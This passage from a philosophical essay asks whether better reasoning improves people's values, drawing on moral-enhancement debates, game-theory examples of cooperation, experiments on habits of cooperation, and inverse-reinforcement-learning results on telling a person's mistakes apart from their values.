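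Some invented figures show how the danger grows. Suppose that anyone able to build such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people have the ability and each has a chance p of using it, the chance of at least one attack in the year is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People able to build the weapon | Each person's yearly chance of using it | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
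|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

In the third row, the enhancement that spread the ability also makes everyone ten times less likely to misuse it, but an attack is still about 95 times as likely as at the start. Better reasoning could therefore improve most people's values and still make the world more dangerous.

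Persson and Savulescu concluded that research on cognitive enhancement must go together with research on moral enhancement. By moral enhancement they meant strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, biologically if possible, though they thought biological methods were probably a long way off. They granted that cognitive enhancement had benefits, but didn't try to work out whether the benefits outweighed the risk.

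The bioethicist John Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) was partly a reply to the philosopher Thomas Douglas, who had suggested weakening emotions that get in the way of good conduct, such as an aversion to people of another race. Harris thought that racism consists largely of bad inferences and false beliefs, such as the belief that some group is stupid or dangerous, and that evidence and logic are the obvious remedy. He therefore saw education and reasoning, perhaps helped by cognitive enhancement, as the main route to better morals. He also feared that altering people's emotions directly would take away their freedom to do wrong, and he saw no virtue in good conduct without that freedom.

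Some history fits Harris's account well. Most people who burned witches believed that witches did terrible harm, and without that belief few of them would have wanted to burn anyone. Other cases fit it badly. A swindler's beliefs about his victims are usually accurate, and if they were more accurate he would steal more. Even a racist's false beliefs may be excuses for an aversion he already had. If so, he may soon replace any belief that someone refutes.

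Persson and Savulescu answered Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013). They said that being good requires knowing what is good and wanting it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders, and that cognitive enhancement doesn't supply that motive. They also denied that their proposal would make people less free, arguing that nobody thinks people who are kind by nature are less free than everyone else.

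Douglas replied the same year that Harris's objections showed only that changing emotions directly would sometimes be wrong. He accepted that further argument might strengthen one of them, the worry that people could adjust the wrong emotions and make themselves worse. Harris developed this part of his case in *How to be Good* (2016), arguing that acting well requires a judgment about what is best all things considered, and that warm feelings can't supply it. A parent's love, for instance, can lead to gross unfairness towards other people's children.

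The two sides are partly talking about different people. Harris is most convincing about those who would behave well if they understood what they were doing. Persson and Savulescu mainly fear a small minority who already understand perfectly well, so how the average person responds to education hardly matters to their argument.

Harris's argument, like those of Brandt, Smith and Singer, requires a harmful value to rest on something reasoning can affect. The value may rest on a false belief, or on an association that fades when the person examines it closely. It may conflict with something else he cares about, as the love of dangerous sports did, or with his wish to be able to justify himself. Even Smith's later argument can change only someone who minds being a defective agent. None of these arguments would move Caligula. Whether living people with cruel or selfish values resemble him or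 the man whose sport frightened his family depends on how they acquired those values and what else they care about.

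## The view that values and reasoning shape each other through the world's response

Zhu's selfish man learned his selfishness from other people, or believes he did. Other people seem cold and selfish to him, so he behaves the same way by default. People who get nothing from him give him little back, which confirms his opinion of them. Zhu thought that if the man fully understood what was going on, he might try being generous as an experiment. Others might be generous in return, and eventually he might stop being selfish altogether.

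On this account, all the man's evidence supports his selfishness, so reviewing it won't make him less selfish, though living differently might. Zhu expected amplification to improve people's decision-making a great deal, but usually not enough to bring about that change. Even a vastly cleverer version of the man might not notice that his own conduct was causing the coldness. He would be especially likely to miss this if he believed his values were fixed for life, since he would see no point in trying to live differently.

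### The favour Frank never does

Suppose Frank works in a warehouse where people sometimes ask one another to cover an evening shift. Covering a shift lowers his comfort by 4 units, and having someone cover for him raises it by 10. His colleagues agree to 70 per cent of requests from people who cover for others, and to 10 per cent of requests from people who never do. Frank has never covered for anyone, so he sees only the 10 per cent rate, and he assumes it would be the same whatever he did.

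| In each round, Frank... | What he thinks it is worth | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| refuses to cover | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| covers the shift | 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3 | 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3 |

Frank refuses every time and gets 1 a round when he could have 3. Game theorists call a pattern like this a self-confirming equilibrium. In the definition given by Levine and Fudenberg (1993) in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player does the best he can given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens during play but can be wrong about situations that never arise. The better-known Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each player must be doing the best he can given what the others would really do. Frank is not doing so, because he would gain 2 a round by covering shifts. His colleagues correctly expect him to refuse.

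More thought about his own experience won't show Frank whether his colleagues reward people who help or treat everyone alike. Both hypotheses predict that a man who never helps will get help 10 per cent of the time, so both fit everything he has seen equally well. When he applies Bayes' rule, the two likelihoods cancel and his odds stay where they started.

Covering one shift would tell him something new. Suppose he gives the better hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, and suppose that one trial would settle the matter. The trial is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.4 to him, which is 3.4 less than he gets by refusing. If the better hypothesis turns out to be true, he gains 2 in every later round. Over N rounds, trying pays when:

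0.1 × 2 × (N − 1) > 3.4, or N > 18

If Frank plans to leave after ten rounds, he is right to keep refusing, even though he is wrong about his colleagues.

A real trial would settle much less. Even helpful colleagues fail to return three favours in ten. If Frank's first favour goes unreturned, his estimate should fall from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent under Bayes' rule. On the same assumptions, he would then need more than 54 further rounds to justify a second attempt. A single unreturned favour can therefore easily convince him that his view of people was right, even if he was only unlucky.

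Other kinds of thinking might still help him. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) developed a stricter version of the idea, in which players also use what they know about one another's payoffs. Frank could ask himself what his colleagues want. They need cover too, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with anyone who provides it. He could also notice that a woman on his shift who covers for everybody never has trouble finding cover. If such thoughts raised his estimate from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, trying would be worthwhile over as few as five rounds. So better reasoning can show Frank that the experiment is worth doing, though he still has to do it.

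### Playing with the same people again

Repetition can make generosity worthwhile even for someone who knows he is selfish. In the public-goods game described earlier, where each unit given returns 0.4 to each of the four players, a selfish person who plays once gives nothing. Now suppose that after each round there is a chance d that the same four play another. The other three each give 10 every round until someone doesn't, and then never give again.

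A player who always gives 10 gets 26 a round. One who keeps everything gets 32 once and 20 in every round after that. Giving pays at least as well when:

26 / (1 − d) ≥ 32 + 20d / (1 − d), or d ≥ 1/2

The player who keeps his money gains 6 immediately and loses 6 in each later round. When d is one half, there is one later round on average, so he can expect to break even.

The players can also get stuck. If the other three will give nothing no matter what he does, a player who puts in 10 ends the round with 14 instead of 20. Frank had a mistaken belief, but these players can be stuck without one, and a player who experimented alone would only lose money. They can do better only if several of them change together.

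Neither example fully supports Zhu's conclusion. Frank covers shifts because he gets 3 that way and 1 otherwise, and the player gives 10 because he would lose more later if he kept the money. They behave better, but perhaps only because they have revised a belief about what benefits them, as Frank did when he worked out how much Dan's car was saving him in taxis. The player will keep his money if he learns that this round is the last, and Frank will refuse to cover a shift for a temporary worker who leaves tomorrow. A follower of Hume could accept both models and still say that nobody's values have changed.

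### How a means might become an end

Habit might guide Frank's actions more than his calculations do. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, suggests that the parts of the brain that look like values may resemble a Q-function, a learned estimate of how much reward an action will bring in a given situation. A learner can keep this estimate without remembering the reasons for it.

A simple version of the idea moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result:

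new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose Frank's feeling about covering shifts starts at −3, and each shift he covers brings an average reward of 3. After eleven shifts, his feeling has risen above the 1 he gets from refusing. After forty, it is close to 3, and by then he may simply like helping out. When the temporary worker asks, Frank says yes before it occurs to him that he will get nothing in return.

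This looks a lot like wanting to help for its own sake, because Frank isn't thinking about a return. But the same rule can also remove that desire. He loses 4 on each shift he covers for a temporary worker and gets nothing back, so after about six of them his estimate falls below zero. Most parents still love their children after far more than six bad evenings. If people learn to care about others in this way, they must also have some means of making that care last.

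Taylor argues more broadly against the idea that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't change. She accepts that intelligent minds needn't all end up with the same goals. But she rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, formulated by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to pursue it. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge, and she calls such values oblique.

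One of Taylor's reasons is that people's values depend on how they understand the world. Someone may value free will and then learn enough physics to doubt that it exists, at least as he had imagined it. He has to decide what, if anything, his old value now applies to, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate it. She also notes that people who think a lot about puzzles, such as whether an exact copy of a person would be the same person, often reach conclusions others find bizarre. They seem to change their values to make them more consistent, and she finds it hard to describe this as learning new facts about how to satisfy the old ones.

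Taylor's most technical argument uses logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. A growing number of computer programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, so their probabilities could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but the betting keeps adjusting them to fit the probabilities of other statements. Taylor suggests that values may likewise differ from one reasoner to another but still change as each reasoner thinks.

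She observes that people can switch between calling themselves selfish at bottom and calling themselves altruistic at bottom while behaving much the same. Frank, for example, might say that he helps his colleagues because it pays, or that he likes them and the favours they return are a bonus. If he could sincerely say either, there may be no fact about which is the means and which is the end.

None of this determines whether Frank's values get better or worse. A mind that becomes more consistent as it learns may become crueller, like the man who hardened himself towards the beaten dog. Taylor roughly guesses that values are only "3 degrees" short of being fully determined by intelligence, but she says it's unclear what question that number answers. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further and casts doubt on whether even a very simple goal would survive open-ended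 reflection. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on LessWrong, pointed out in a comment on Taylor's post that it matters as much as ever which values minds end up with, as long as they can still end up with different ones.

### Twenty minutes of cooperation

Researchers can test whether habits of cooperation extend to people who can offer nothing in return. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory play a series of prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 4 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 5 or 6, depending on the group, and the cooperator earned nothing.

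In one group, each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing for another round, so people could earn more by keeping a partner's goodwill. In the other group, the chance was only one in eight, so a player who defected on a cooperator gained 2 points at once and risked less than half a point of later earnings. Most people in the first group learned to cooperate, and most in the second learned to defect. The experimenters gave the second group more money at the start so that the cooperators wouldn't be more generous later merely because they had become richer.

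Everyone then made one-off decisions with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one person divides 100 units with another who has no say. In the trust game, one player can hand over 50 units, which the experimenters triple, and the other decides how much of the 150 to send back. Peysakhovich and Rand also ran a separate online experiment with 237 Americans, in which the recipients in the dictator game had not played in the earlier rounds.

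| Average share given to the other person | After cooperative games | After uncooperative games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, laboratory | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Returned in the trust game, laboratory | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Dictator game, online, recipient an outsider | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The dictator game resembles the case of the temporary worker, because the recipient can't repay anything. The earlier games did change people's beliefs. Those who had cooperated expected partners in the trust game to send back 48 units, while the others expected 33. But an expectation about what the recipient will do can't explain generosity to someone who does nothing. A dictator might still give more because he thinks the recipient is kind and deserves it. Peysakhovich and Rand designed the online version to make that explanation less likely, though they say they can't rule it out completely.

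In a second laboratory experiment, with 122 new participants, those who had played the cooperative games were more willing to pay to punish a stranger for treating someone else selfishly. This suggests that they had learned a standard of conduct and applied it to others as well as themselves.

The study doesn't show how much anyone's values changed. It had no comparison group that skipped the repeated games, so cooperating may have made people kinder, or defecting may have made them meaner. It also didn't measure how long the effect lasted. Peysakhovich and Rand discuss two other experiments in which cooperation fell quickly once the rules stopped supporting it, much as Frank's liking for helping would fade if nobody returned his help. They reply that the rules of ordinary life tend to stay the same, so people keep getting the same training every day.

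Peysakhovich and Rand's most awkward result for Zhu comes from a short test of three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The earlier games clearly affected giving among the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but they found no significant effect among the 31 who got all three right. They think experience trains quick, automatic responses, which careful thinkers override when they see that the situation is different. If so, amplification might let Frank reason his way out of the kindness he picked up at the warehouse. It might equally protect him from picking up coldness there, since the careful thinkers were less affected in either direction. But 31 people is a small group, and careful thinkers may differ from the rest in many other ways.

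### Do cleverer people build a kinder world?

Intelligence might also affect the other half of the loop by changing how people treat one another. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave volunteers at the University of Warwick an intelligence test. They then invited the volunteers back to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against people with similar scores, without telling them the basis for the grouping. In each round, two cooperators earned 48 each and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing.

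High- and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the early games. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring groups. The main difference was that low scorers more often defected straight after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 extra points but lost their partner's goodwill, which was worth far more. Their partners defected in return, so a small difference in how often players broke cooperation grew into a large difference in how much the two groups cooperated.

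Who people played with also mattered. Proto and colleagues estimated that a player of any given ability earned about 3 points less per round in a session of low scorers than in a mixed one. In the mixed sessions, cooperation rose among both high and low scorers. High scorers were, if anything, quicker to defect in response to a defection, and the others may have learned from this that defecting didn't benefit them.

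But the high scorers don't seem to have cared more about their partners. When the researchers asked people whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, the high scorers' advantage largely disappeared, except in one session. Defecting on a reliable partner was still a bad choice in those shorter games, since a player risked an expected 23 points to gain 2. So the high scorers didn't always work out what would earn them the most points, but people who valued cooperation for its own sake would presumably have cooperated more.

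In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players had less trust in partners with lower scores. Someone who had just become a quadrillion times more powerful would have an extreme version of this problem with everyone he met.

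Together, the Harvard and Warwick results suggest that reasoning could improve values indirectly. Good reasoners sustain cooperation, and living among cooperators makes people more generous to strangers. But no one in either study went through both steps, and experience seemed to change the careful thinkers at Harvard least. The people who sustain cooperation may therefore not be the ones who become more generous because of it.

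### Dewey on ends and means

In these experiments, the players learn how to get what they want, and the researchers check whether this also changes what they want. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that learning how to get what we want was hard to separate from learning what to want. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people form their aims in response to particular difficulties, and judge them partly by what it takes to achieve them and what follows when they do. He saw an aim as a working plan that experience can show to be a bad one.

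Dewey borrowed an example from a comic essay by Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste so much that they keep building houses, shutting pigs in them and burning them down. Dewey said that if ends had value apart from the means, this would not be absurd, because the villagers wanted roast pork and had found a way to get it.

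Hume had an easy reply. The villagers want houses as well as pork, and they are giving up too many houses to get pork. Once they see this, they will buy an oven, but they will like pork as much as before.

This reply is harder to apply to wants that the means themselves produce. Suppose Frank starts covering shifts to get favours back, which means spending evenings with people he used to avoid. One of them turns out to be funny, and another is looking after a sick father. Frank starts to care how things go for them. The evenings didn't satisfy an earlier desire for their company, unless he already had a general wish for friends, as a defender of fixed values would say. Dewey's account fits this case well, but it predicts only that experience will revise Frank's ends, not that it will improve them. Another man might spend the same evenings and come to despise his colleagues.

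### Slavery

In the LessWrong dispute over whether slavery was a factual or a moral error, one participant thought the two sides were using the word "epistemic" differently. One side called an error epistemic only if new information would correct it in an ideal reasoner, while the other called it epistemic if new information would correct it in a human being. This participant thought that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could keep its morals and beliefs separate, but that people can't. The commenter who had proposed slavery as an example withdrew it and suggested religious beliefs about the age of the earth instead.

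That may have been too quick. A slaveholder was in a similar position to Frank at the warehouse, because he helped to produce the evidence for his own opinions. People who worked under threat had no reason to work hard when nobody was watching, or to tell their owner what they thought. He could observe them for years, describe their conduct accurately, and still conclude that they were lazy and sly by nature. He couldn't see how they would behave in freedom unless somebody freed them. But he also gained from slavery, and he might have kept it even if he had known the truth.

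The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people can learn about morality roughly as they learn about other things, by trying out ways of living and seeing how well they work. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she applies this idea to Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies that replaced slavery with free labour. Former owners and freed people disagreed about what free labour meant, and the freed people's resistance to the terms they were offered helped settle the question. Without their participation, the former owners would have both run the experiment and judged its results. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone they affect can help design and interpret them.

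She doesn't expect private reflection to have the same effect, because people with power over others tend to find reasons for keeping it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture of hers that begins with John Newton, an Englishman who had worked in the slave trade. He was deeply religious, but the trade didn't trouble his conscience at the time. He came to view it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it in earnest.

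HistPhil (2023) describes a challenge to slavery that included pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures of plantation life, petitions to Parliament from local societies, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution held the movement back for a time. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, after persistent campaigning in Britain and resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic. This history suggests that arguments had more effect once enslaved people and their allies had made sure that ignoring them had consequences. It doesn't show that argument was useless, since much of the campaigning gave people reasons to oppose slavery.

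But resistance alone doesn't explain the result. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours summarises an interview in which the historian Christopher Brown points out that slaves had attacked slavery in many earlier civilisations. None of those societies produced a lasting moral campaign to abolish it. The British movement seems to be the only one that took hold independently, which suggests that the movement might never have happened. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces its start in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. If he is right, the world's response to slavery failed to correct people for thousands of years, and then succeeded partly by luck.

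We also need a way to tell learning from mere change. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging how the norms changed, so that we don't have to assume from the start that the new ones are better. She thinks we have a reason to call the result progress if a society changed its norms by reducing bias or by trying out new ways of living. This test is sensible for people who already think that favouring oneself distorts moral judgement, but a slaveholder who saw nothing wrong with favouring himself could call the same process a defeat.

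### Values that reality doesn't test

Dai raised a broader difficulty in an online discussion about how to improve philosophical thinking. Another participant had argued that people go least astray when they quickly see from real-world results that they are wrong, and that philosophy makes no progress without such feedback. Dai asked what feedback anyone could get about what to value for its own sake. He thought people might still make progress on this question through ordinary philosophical argument, though very slowly.

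The other participant replied that reality does test values, through natural selection and competition between cultures. He thought the choice among the values that survive was probably arbitrary, except that people's own wishes about their values might rule some out. Dai then asked how he could know that. No observation shows that the remaining values are equally good, so the claim that they are is unsupported if only observation can settle questions. Slavery makes the reply look even weaker, because societies that practised it survived and often flourished for millennia, so a test based on survival did not rule it out.

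Dai's point also applies to Frank. Covering shifts teaches him that he can get 3 a round instead of 1. If he comes to care about his colleagues while doing it, that is a further effect of the evenings he spends with them. No result at the warehouse could show him that he was mistaken not to care before. People like Frank may still usually become kinder this way, because most need other people and have to spend time with them.

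Zhu's button would remove that need. Suppose Frank becomes so powerful that everyone covers for him out of fear whenever he asks. Refusing to help is now worth 10 to him, and helping is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Even if his beliefs about other people are perfectly accurate and he repeats the experiment as often as he likes, each act of kindness will leave him 4 worse off, because others would cover for him anyway.

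## Whether a mistake can be told apart from a value

Frank's card debt was a decision error only because he would rather have had the $1,000 a year it cost him. But suppose he likes knowing his savings are there more than he would like anything else $1,000 could buy. Then he has been paying for something he wants, and an adviser who talks him into emptying the account has overridden one of his values while trying to correct a mistake.

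Correcting people's errors without changing their values requires telling the two apart. Philosophers can stipulate that Caligula makes no mistakes, but someone has to find out whether a living person is making any.

### One refusal and four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could tell a person's mistakes from their values by watching their behaviour. They were writing about AI systems that learn what people want this way (inverse reinforcement learning), but a human observer has the same problem.

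They treat a person as a combination of two things. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner p turns those wants into a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

R represents the person's values, and the planner p represents their decision procedure, including every bias, false belief and slip. The observer sees only π and tries to infer p and R from it.

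Suppose a stranger asks a man called Leo for $20 for a hostel bed, and Leo gives him nothing. Leo may be selfish and competent, or he may be kind but wrongly believe that the stranger has a home. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework also allows two odder explanations.

| Explanation | How much he wants to refuse | How much he wants to give | How he chooses | What he would do if amplification perfected his choices |
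|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and competent | 1 | 0 | Takes what he wants most | Refuse |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever he wants | Either |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | Takes what he wants least | Give |
| Kind and mistaken | 0 | 1, if the stranger needs a bed | Takes what he wants most, given a false belief | Give |

All four men walk past, but a helper who repaired Leo's planner and kept his values would turn some of them into donors and leave others unchanged.

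Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can produce the policy whatever reward function it receives. So Leo's conduct is compatible with his wanting anything.

Watching Leo for longer doesn't help, since they assume that the observer already knows the whole of π. Suppose the stranger shows Leo an eviction notice, and Leo hands over the money. He may have been kind all along, or the notice may have upset him so much that he gave away $20 he would rather have kept. If he is kind, his error was refusing, and an adviser would tell him more about the lives of homeless people. But if he is selfish, his error was giving, and an adviser would teach him to stay calm when homeless people approach him.

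Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. For instance, doubling every number in R doesn't change which action Leo wants most. The ambiguity about his planner is much worse. A helper's regret is how far the result of its actions falls short of the best result available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does for a person whose wants are unknown, some possible reward function would make its regret at least half the worst possible.

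### Why the simplest explanation isn't the sensible one

Most people would dismiss the reversed Leo as absurd. When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, so it seems natural to do the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the planner and the reward function.

Some invented figures show why this fails. Suppose the shortest program for Leo's policy has a million lines, and applying a planner to a reward function takes ten more. Adding those ten lines to any program for a planner and a reward function that fit Leo gives a program for his policy, so the program for the pair must have at least 999,990 lines. Now take the million-line program and add ten lines that make it ignore the reward function, which is zero everywhere. This describes the indifferent Leo in 1,000,010 lines,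 at most 20 more than the minimum.

The other odd explanations are nearly as short. One pairs a competent planner with a reward of 1 for whatever Leo does and 0 for anything else. Another reverses both that planner and that reward, which adds only a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to separate that distortion from how much each person really likes chocolate. Whether a choice counts as a mistake also depends on who is judging. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle were rational, people disagreed,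 and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This part of the case is a conjecture, and it depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account of Leo takes a single character. But the problem of reversal remains even if the conjecture is false. A few extra lines turn the sensible account, whatever it is, into its exact opposite, in which Leo hates everything he seems to love and always fails to avoid it. A preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose between the two accounts.

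### Assumptions that restore an answer

People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. Even a weak one, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, is enough to rule out the reversed Leo.

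Separating kindness from ignorance takes more. Suppose Leo would pay up to w dollars to get a homeless man a bed, and thinks there is a probability q that this man is homeless. He refuses when:

q × w < 20

If we assume Leo judged the man's need accurately, at 0.8, then w must be below $25. If we assume he would pay $50, then q must be below 0.4. Without an assumption about either number, his refusal is as ambiguous as Frank's and Greg's were.

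*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. Both groups assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, with some allowance for factors the observer can't see. This approach can work very well. Google Maps applied it to 110 million trips to learn what travellers care about in a route, and the quality of its recommendations improved by 16 to 24 per cent. But drivers mostly know which roads they like, and nobody needs to decide whether those preferences are morally mistaken.

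Researchers often allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. In a common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(V/τ), where V is its value to the person and τ measures how careless the person is. If giving is worth 2 more to Leo than refusing and his τ is 1, he gives 88 per cent of the time. He would give just as often if giving were worth 4 more and his τ were 2. So a man who cares a lot about giving but chooses carelessly can give as often as one who cares less but chooses more carefully.

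*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) sets out when an observer can recover both numbers in a class of competitive games. The observer must know the overall scale of the rewards, the data must vary enough to separate the things the players care about, and the players can't choose completely at random. These conditions solve the problem of carelessness, but only if errors are random. Leo's error wouldn't be, because his belief that the stranger has a home would lead him to the same wrong choice every night.

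Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to Leo's case. They note that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate someone. In their model, a person's total reward is:

own reward + λ × the average reward of the others in the group

λ is the weight a person gives to others' welfare relative to his own. It is 0 for a selfish person, 1 for someone who cares about both equally, and negative for someone hostile. Watching a single group leaves the rewards ambiguous, even if the observer knows everyone's λ. Watching each person in at least two sufficiently different groups can remove most of the ambiguity, because an explanation that fits his conduct in one group may fail in the other. However, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that people know what the others in their group want. This is reasonable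 among friends, but it excludes cases where a kind person misjudges what a stranger wants.

Another approach is to get the missing information from another source. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how wants turn into behaviour from cases in which the wants are already known, though someone still has to say what the people in those cases wanted. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how much of a person's values an observer can recover from their feedback, given a model of their beliefs. If we knew that Leo thought the stranger had a home, we could stop treating his refusal as evidence of selfishness. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward function that reproduces the players' strategic behaviour, but it still assumes that some of them play almost optimally.

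Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls, so they will show their cards. She may want Bob's money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

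So there may be a fact about what Alice wants even where her behaviour doesn't reveal it, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise. But we can learn what a program's parts are for from its labels only if the labels are accurate, and a brain has no labels. A neuroscientist who found the activity that made Leo walk on would still have to decide whether it was a want or a belief.

### What happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong

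No model of how people choose will ever be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much this matters for the three models researchers use most. One assumes people choose perfectly, and the other two allow for different kinds of noise.

If the model is correct, the remaining ambiguity about values does no harm while the person's circumstances stay the same, but the inferred values may give bad guidance in new ones. Leo might be polite to his boss because he values courtesy or because he is afraid of losing his job, and both explanations predict his behaviour equally well until he no longer needs the job. Amplification changes a person's circumstances, and Zhu's button would change them enormously.

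If the model is wrong, the results can be much worse. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. They proved that even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about what his actions lead to, can produce an error of 0.5. The observer makes the second kind of mistake if he assumes Leo knew that his $20 would get a homeless man off the street.

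These are worst cases, and they don't show that most inferences go so badly wrong. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a poor model of human behaviour also led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Still, their results make it risky to assume that a roughly correct account of someone's mistakes will give a roughly correct account of his values.

People disagree about whether impatience is a mistake. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. In a month, they will want to reverse that second choice. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extended their analysis of ambiguity to people who show it. An observer who knew exactly how someone discounts would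 still have to decide whether to help them take the money now or keep to their earlier plan to wait.

### Values that people haven't settled

The work on inferring rewards assumes that Leo has a reward function to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt this. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health. A utility function records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why, so it is a poor guide to what he would want in a new situation. Any set of choices also fits some utility function. If a man buys ten apples and then two oranges, he may like apples better, or his utility function may assign 1 to buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges.

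Some values may not fit on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent, since an extra $10 on one side wouldn't decide the matter. A utility function has to score one option higher or score them equally, and neither would describe her preferences accurately.

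They suggest that people judge the options separately by each value, weigh the values against one another as far as they can, and then decide. Perhaps Leo cares about both kindness and thrift but has never worked out how much a stranger's night indoors should count against $20. He was late, so he walked on. In that case his refusal was neither a mistake nor a sign of selfishness. If he thinks about it for an hour and decides to give next time, he has settled a question he had left open, which changes his values slightly but doesn't correct an error.

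A follower of Hume could reply that Leo was already disposed to settle it that way, and that this disposition was his value all along. That reply is less convincing if the result depends on how the hour begins. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their own values differently when an interviewer changed the order of the questions. If Leo would choose kindness after starting with one question and thrift after starting with another, he had two dispositions, and neither was obviously his real value.

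Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose recognising mistakes by assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental capacity. They say this "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. On this assumption, Leo may be a kind man who saved ten minutes by not checking the stranger's story. The assumption also makes the reversed Leo implausible, because finding the worst option every time takes as much effort as finding the best. It is less useful for ruling out a selfish Leo who didn't ask because he was afraid he would then feel obliged to pay.

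They would also treat decisions made after long deliberation as better evidence of what a person prefers, which someone who thinks that reasoning corrects values might welcome. But deliberation may also weaken people's sympathies. The careful players in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, for example, may have talked themselves out of a habit of kindness. If deliberation can have this effect, it isn't a neutral way to find out what people cared about beforehand.

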